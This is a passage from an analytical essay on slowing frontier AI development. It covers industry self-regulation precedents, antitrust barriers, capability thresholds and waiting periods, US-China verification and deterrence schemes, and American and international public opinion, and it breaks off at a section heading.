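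The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade every nuclear plant, and chief executives hear the results in front of their peers. Poor grades lead to higher insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly improving safety. He thinks it worked partly because the utilities knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, and partly because a government regulator backed it.

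AI developers may share that fear, but they lack the regional monopolies that most utilities had. A utility with a monopoly could shut down a plant for repairs without losing customers to a rival. Chemical companies do compete, and their Responsible Care programme worked less well. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members were improving their environmental record more slowly than companies that had not joined. The programme had no real sanctions at the time, so it may have attracted companies that wanted a better reputation without making the improvements.

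A standards body that limited how fast its members could develop AI might break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when rivals agree to limit what they produce. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to introduce them before a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An agreement among AI companies to hold back new models would look similar, even though the motive would be better.

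A good motive may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, saying that this was a question for Congress. The argument for pacing AI rests on a very similar claim about the dangers of competition.

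Companies cannot get clear advice in advance either. In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and said they would enforce the law case by case. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) has urged them to issue new guidelines explaining how they would weigh a collaboration's benefits against its harm to competition. Trump's officials are unlikely to sue over an accord he signed himself, but customers can also sue for three times their losses.

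Competition law is a good reason to involve the government, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The objection is strongest against a private agreement on speed. Each company can still decide on its own to slow down, and companies can generally share test methods or warn each other about security flaws. They can also lobby together for a law that limits them all, since courts protect joint petitions to the government. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and he wants the government to convene the talks and grant narrow exemptions. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate through a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The government used this in 2020 to get medical supplies to hospitals.

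### Limits tied to capability

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a 22 November essay, he called for common measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on monitoring, because models are becoming harder to follow as they grow more capable. Unlike the Accord, a capability threshold restricts speed directly. It also resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as safety allows.

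OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and lower scores are better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

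Perplexity improves quite smoothly as companies train larger models, so it could show a threshold approaching. But it is awkward to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each needing half a bit of information per character. If one divides the text into tokens of four characters, its perplexity is 4. If the other uses tokens of five characters, its perplexity is about 5.7. Companies could fix this by agreeing to measure bits per character, but they would also all need to use the same test text, which none of their models had seen in training.

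A more serious problem is that perplexity misses some of what makes models capable. According to Diario TI, Pachocki himself acknowledges that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Under this rule, a company close to a threshold would want its model to look weaker, so it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common yardstick, and it may well be useful for that, but it would be easy to evade as the sole trigger for a binding limit.

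### A waiting period in law

A law can bind companies that would not sign an agreement. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successor. Without a wait, each new model could immediately start work on the next, and the time between models could shrink until people had no time to check the results. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though Amodei says it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

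Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, which he considers optimistic, that six more generations of Claude would come between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, whereas with the proposed legal wait the total would be between 12 and 18 months.

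Gould and Bostock, who account for continued use of the previous model, estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of only 126 days. The wait may still be worthwhile because it gives evaluators a fixed period with each model before anyone builds on it, but it cannot replace a limit on the pace of research itself.

Enforcement would depend on terms that are hard to define. A developer could release a series of slightly improved models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own wait, but a model that writes better training software for a safety project may also speed up capability research. To work, a legal wait therefore needs evaluators embedded in the company, because an inspector who sees only the finished product can't check who used a model and for what.

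A law can also fail if companies follow its wording but not its purpose. thezvi doubts that legislators could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could game it too if they chose. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. Independent auditors would help only if they could reject a bad report. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even when they have complied with the new rules.

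Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But American law can't bind Chinese developers, so any domestic limit strict enough to erase the American lead would need to be paired with a treaty or some other way to slow China.

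### Would such rules protect the incumbents?

When large companies ask for regulation, they may hope it will hurt smaller rivals more than it hurts them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bills in Congress have already drawn this objection. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, examines the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 with provisions that OpenAI's lobbyists support. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate.

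The bill does not put that burden on start-ups, because it applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The essay's better argument is that a growing company could run out of money while waiting for an assessor if only a few organisations qualify and each appointment takes months. The bill's sponsors partly anticipated this and would have the Government Accountability Office study the market for assessors every year. Setting a deadline for each assessment and requiring reasons for every refusal would deal with more of the problem.

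An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one, but a waiting period or a cap on capability mainly holds back the leader and gives followers time to catch up. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would probably hold Anthropic back more than a challenger still a year behind, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out. A requirement for expensive security at every frontier developer is easier to explain that way, even if it is also a good idea.

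Protecting incumbents might even make the race safer, since in most of the formal models danger grows with the number of competitors. But it would leave fewer companies in control of a very powerful technology. Those companies would have less reason to treat their customers well and more money to spend on weakening the rules.

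## How can rival governments agree on limits?

Washington can limit American developers itself, but it would need Beijing's agreement to limit Chinese ones. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as a form of military cooperation between potential enemies. It could make war less likely, limit the damage if war came and reduce the cost of preparing for it. The two sides can cooperate without trusting each other, but both must prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, as the players do in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Each side also needs to know that the other can't gain much by cheating.

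### Catching a cheat in time

Suppose two countries pause AI development and one secretly resumes. The other has to notice, decide what the evidence means, and restart its own programme or respond in some other way. The agreement is stable only if all of this takes less time than the cheater needs to gain a decisive lead. If detection takes five months and the response takes two, the other country can respond in time when the cheater needs a year to gain that lead, but not when it needs six months.

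Responding to a violation is often harder than detecting it. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé warned that a government that discovers a violation may find reasons to do nothing. A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty likewise separated the task of collecting information from those of judging whether a violation mattered and taking countermeasures in time.

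*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this condition to a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress would come from absorbing the leader's discoveries, but it would have less left to absorb as it caught up.

If both countries pause, their capabilities stop improving while their stocks of computing power keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year, because doubling the number of chips does not double the speed of research. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would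 be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without a timely discovery is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. If the chance of discovery in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, so it is no better than restraint once *q* reaches about 32 percent. Inspectors with less time have to search harder to reach that chance of discovery. If they have *w* months, enough monitoring costs each country about 10.3/*w*. Since restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay for it once *w* falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

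The date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
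| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matching safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Even when the agreement can hold, racing is also an equilibrium, so governments might not reach a deal that the model shows is possible.

### How much weight the dates can bear

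Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and has no evidence for them, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that time runs short is more robust, because growing computing power leads to it under every set of payoffs Gan tries.

The standard for deterrence is also rather weak. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting that 68 percent to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for even on the first day.

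The threat to restart must also be believable. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the chance is 80 percent, and a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This suggests that fear of catastrophe is not enough to support a treaty, because the same fear makes it harder to punish a breach.

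Gan also treats cheating as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the same example, a leader that waits for its scheduled restart after 36 months still builds AI that surpasses human scientists before the follower does. When the follower passes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

Finally, Gan assumes that the secret programme grows along with the country's computing power. If inspectors sent every new chip to a monitored site, a secret programme could use only the chips hidden at the start. The country's growing stock of chips would then matter mainly if it openly expelled the inspectors and used them all.

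### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the best-known proposal for such an agreement, Plan A, in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Larsen, one of its creators, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

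*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the project, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Companies would keep developing AI up to a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate.

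The project expects to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips and assumes that China would use the rest to build the most dangerous AI it could. It calculates that this would take more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. The estimate of hidden chips is uncertain. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

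The project doesn't recommend a permanent pause, partly because of the risk from hidden chips. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the longer a pause lasts, the more likely someone is to secretly build superintelligence, and the pause would probably collapse within years or decades. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually need only the sort of hardware a university owns.

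Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two are not directly comparable, because the countries in Gan's example pause much earlier, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but can't yet match the best scientists. But Plan A also deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. In Gan's model, this makes an agreement harder to keep, because a cheater starts closer to the frontier.

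Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that if the deal collapsed after some years, the countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A would therefore have them destroy the data centres built since the deal. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's machines, or build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

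If this worked, it would largely reset Gan's clock. But by 2036 in the scenario, only about 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and AI does most of the other work. Destroying the new data centres would wreck the economy, so each government would be giving its rival the power to do it enormous harm. Each might also doubt that its rival would ever use that power over an ambiguous violation.

The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect it to AI research if the rules broke down. A simpler remedy is to limit the number of chips instead of what companies do with them. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that this would be easier to enforce, though it would give up some of the economic growth meant to make the deal attractive.

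Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### What inspectors could check

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than ideas. About 90 percent of the most advanced ones come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record most new chips before anyone could hide them.

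The number of chips limits the size of a training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training. A thousand chips would need nearly three years to do the same. This is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits on the number of operations in a training run with a system for tracking chips.

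*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways to check compliance by what each requires. A state can use satellites, energy data, customs records and whistleblowers without its rival's permission, but it needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Other methods depend on chips that could report their location or activity. IFP, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power unilaterally, which would be useful whether or not China agreed to inspections.

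Satellites can find the largest data centres, and the cooling equipment on the roof gives a rough idea of how much power they use. But 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that its researchers may miss sites that use less than 100 megawatts. A site near that threshold could run about 70,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, which is enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about nine days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sensibly treats satellites as one method among several.

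A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to answer from another place.

Inspectors would also want to know what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check. The developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and the chips store fingerprints of these copies. Inspectors choose a short stretch of training at random, rerun it from the copy saved at its start and check whether the result matches the next copy. If enough stretches match, and together they account for the chips' working time, the developer can't have used those chips for another large run.

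Checks like these would miss several ways of cheating:

- **Better methods.** A researcher can find a way to train the same model with far fewer chips, and the discovery may leave no trace that an inspector could see.
- **Stolen models.** A country that copies a rival's finished model doesn't have to train its own.
- **Research disguised as customer service.** An AI agent that designs better AI uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers' questions, and Plan A would keep data centres that serve customers private.

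*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that negative claims are especially hard to prove. A government can show inspectors what happened in one data centre, but can't easily show that it has no others. The report also discusses a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn how to copy a permitted one, or where to attack the data centre. Gan's model leaves out this trade-off, because the only monitoring cost it includes is money.

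Kokotajlo thinks the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Most of it does not exist yet, though Astral Codex Ten expects it to take only one or two years to develop. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less optimistic. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. He also rejects the claim that the deal would need no trust, since each side would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment and whoever settled disputes. This seems right, but arms control has never removed the need for trust and only has to make cheating risky enough to deter it.

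### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required strict inspections, unlike the biological weapons convention of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Each side first declared where its missiles were, and inspectors visited the sites to check the numbers. They watched the other side destroy its missiles and could demand up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in the first three years. American inspectors also spent 13 years at the gates of a factory in Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20. The factory still made a permitted missile that looked similar from outside, so the inspectors measured large vehicles as they left and could X-ray the cargo.

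The inspections at the Votkinsk missile plant are a good precedent for inspecting chip factories. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors stay for years at a sensitive site, and the inspectors could tell banned goods from permitted ones without learning everything about either. Governments can also change their minds about access. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades before it agreed to these.

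Chips are harder to police than missiles. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, so finding even one banned missile after 1991 would have proved a violation. An AI agreement would leave millions of chips in use, and whether a chip's use broke the rules would depend on the software it ran. A model's weights are also easier to smuggle than a missile, because a spy could email them to another country.

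The two problems also differ greatly in speed. Russia later developed a cruise missile that the United States considered a violation of the treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. The missile never gave Russia anything close to a decisive advantage, so the five-year delay was not disastrous. In Gan's example, a five-year delay would be several times too long even on the first day.

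### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may restrain each other without a treaty, because any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival build AI that could dominate it. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to race for dominance.

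Unlike restarting a paused programme, sabotage can remove a cheater's lead without a new race. It also doesn't require the rival's consent. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the stand-off safer by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

But sabotage still works only if a state detects the threat in time. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, relying on evidence from spies. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that recursive self-improvement might go too fast for other states to recognise it and respond. To be safe, they would have to strike earlier, when the project still looked like ordinary commercial research. An attack at that stage would be hard to justify and easy to mistake for the start of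 a war.

It is also unclear how much an attack would achieve. A cyberattack might delay a training run by weeks but leave copies of the model intact elsewhere. The threat of attack gives developers a reason to hide their data centres, bury them or spread the work across many sites, which makes verification harder. If the United States were far better at sabotage than China, Beijing might see MAIM as American control presented as mutual deterrence.

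A threat of sabotage could prevent the kind of war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear or start one, depending on how clearly both sides understand the limits. The governments would probably understand the limits better if they had negotiated them. Plan A's kill switches use the same threat, but the two governments would agree in advance on when and how to carry it out.

### What governments have agreed so far

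The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but as of early December the talks had produced no known agreement to limit AI development.

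An incident channel could still help if, for example, runaway AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, whose government suspected the attack was deliberate. The channel would work only if the government being contacted answered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members, including the United States, compare testing methods and run joint tests of AI models. They can't order a developer or a government to do anything, and China is not a member. The network is more useful for preparing to verify limits than for enforcing them. Inspectors from different countries will need to agree on what a test result means.

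The United Nations includes both the United States and China but has little power over either. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it, but neither can impose rules. A month later, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

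The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it exempts national defence and doesn't limit how capable AI may become. No international agreement obliges either the United States or China to slow down.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow both countries because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. Regulating first would resemble the opening step in Osgood's method, but the rival must be able to check that step. China could not check an American limit from published rules alone, so the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into some American data centres before it could be sure of getting anything in return.

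## What does the public want, and what do citizens say after deliberating?

A government that took Kokotajlo's advice and limited its own companies first would be asking its voters to accept some risk of falling behind. American polls suggest that many would. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want binding rules for it. But they also want their country to lead, and very few choose a candidate because of AI.

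### Slower, but not stopped

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans about the pace of AI in the autumn of 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent called it too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent considered it too fast in February.

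The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether AI is advancing too quickly may be widening. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought it was. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats thought so but only about half of Republicans. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown between the two polls, which might explain the change, but so might the pollsters' different methods.

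CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to end it.

A pause is also popular when pollsters ask about one directly. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. Sixty-seven percent were in favour, 16 percent were against and 17 percent were unsure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks, which probably raised support.

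The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted that autumn. Its best-known result is that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 found that 61 percent thought AI threatened humanity's future. Roussel and colleagues write that this poll corroborates the 2025 result, but someone can believe AI is a threat and still oppose a prohibition.

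### How the alternatives change the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on what else is on offer. The clearest demonstration is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June by a group that favours stronger regulation. It asked voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
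| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centre | Data centre without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre | Data centre with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

In one question, 63 percent of voters preferred a ban, but only 21 percent did when they could also choose standards, the moderate option. A campaigner and an opponent could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them, but the second is a better measure of what voters want because it comes from a choice that includes the moderate option. The wording of that question still favoured standards, because it described them as guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control and didn't mention that they might fail. The ban was also temporary, lasting until research proved the systems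 safe.

In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Yet when asked to choose between standards and a ban that sounds very similar to this, only 21 percent chose the ban. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't offered an alternative, so the 82 percent figure is evidence of broad sympathy but only weak evidence of which law voters would pick.

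The institute recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join. These panels are cheap, but Pew has found that they can give misleading results for young adults, some of whom give bogus answers. This may help explain why the institute found older people much more worried about AI than younger people, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about AI's speed than people over 60.

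### When the question mentions China

When Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, about 80 percent favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and about 20 percent favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The choice is a little too easy, because the question left out the possibility that being careful might mean falling behind.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey that included that cost in the question. Most voters still chose stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead. In 2023, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, the AI Policy Institute presented the argument that it is "better us than China" in five ways, and most respondents rejected it each time.

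Yet Americans care about leading in AI. In the CBS News survey, most people thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72 percent rated American leadership 6 or higher on a 10-point scale of importance, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43 percent called leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The two surveys may well have found the same opinion, because RAND's headline is based on everyone above the middle of the scale, while Pew's text focuses on those near the top.

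The priorities are clearer when people rate several goals in one survey. About 8 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported the same order in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, writers and others whose livelihoods AI threatens. The sponsored result is easier to believe because AP-NORC, which had no such interest, found the same thing.

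Many Americans are mistaken about which country leads in AI. Pew found that 36 percent think China is more advanced and only 12 percent think the United States is, although American models are about six months ahead on tests. Someone who believes China is ahead has little reason to see stricter rules as giving up a lead. If these people learned that the United States was ahead, they might become more willing to slow down, or they might want to protect the lead.

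None of these questions specified what China would do in return, and a voter might want restraint only if China also held back. Change Research came closest to asking about unilateral restraint, but it asked about stricter rules, which could mean anything from safety tests to a complete halt. The polls are good evidence against the claim that voters demand a race, but weaker evidence that they would support stopping unilaterally.

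### China, Europe and elsewhere

The best comparison between countries is a survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features were combined at random, researchers can measure how much each one affects people's choices.

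Safety mattered most to respondents. Across all seven countries, they chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44 percent, a clear but moderate preference of 12 percentage points. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072), although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation in general.

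Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to agree to a treaty. But the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might support a treaty against superintelligence for other reasons. It is also hard to know how freely Chinese respondents answer questions about what their government should do.

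Worry about AI varies a great deal by country. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62 percent about two years earlier.

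### How much AI weighs with voters

Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote or act, as distinct from what they say about it when a pollster asks. AI had low salience in the November 2026 US midterms. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

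The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is compatible with this, even though it found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Voters could call several issues major, and about nine in ten said the same of government corruption (CBS News, 2026), so an issue could be a major factor for most voters but decide almost no one's vote.

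Local ballots gave people a way to act on their views without changing party. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres that November, and the side opposed to development won 40. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. But people also oppose data centres because they worry about the environment and local resources, so these votes are weak evidence of how fast voters think Anthropic or OpenAI should train its next model.

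Worry about AI has grown. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent were extremely or very worried, up 7 points in two years. Semafor reports that in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. Three quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. These polls measure worry and expectation, so they don't show whether voters care more about AI than about other issues, such as the price of groceries.

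One obstacle to turning public concern about AI into policy is that neither party has made the issue its own. AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, so a voter who cares about it has no obvious way to vote. Another obstacle is that most people think about AI through other concerns, such as the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that voters leaned towards seeing economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI escaping human control. If AI becomes a major election issue because of jobs, politicians may respond with retraining schemes and not address the pace of frontier research.

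### How citizens deliberate

Most people who answer a poll have had little reason to study the question. A citizens' assembly gives a group of people the chance to study it. The organisers typically send invitations to thousands of random households, then draw lots among the people who accept to form a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members listen to experts and campaigners from several sides, question them, and talk in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then vote on recommendations, which the organisers publish.

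A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, usually ends with a questionnaire instead. Participants answer the same questions before and after they deliberate. A control group that doesn't take part shows whether opinion would have changed anyway.

Belgium held a national panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty people selected by lot met over three weekends between February and April and wrote nine messages for political leaders. The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because negotiators had reached a deal on it in December 2023.

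In March 2024, when Taiwan's government was already trying to stop fake investment advertisements, its digital ministry texted random phone numbers to invite people to a consultation on deepfakes and online fraud. About 450 of them met by video in small groups. They strongly supported making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July parliament passed an anti-fraud law with that requirement. The consultation probably gave the government support for a policy it already wanted.

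### When companies ask the public

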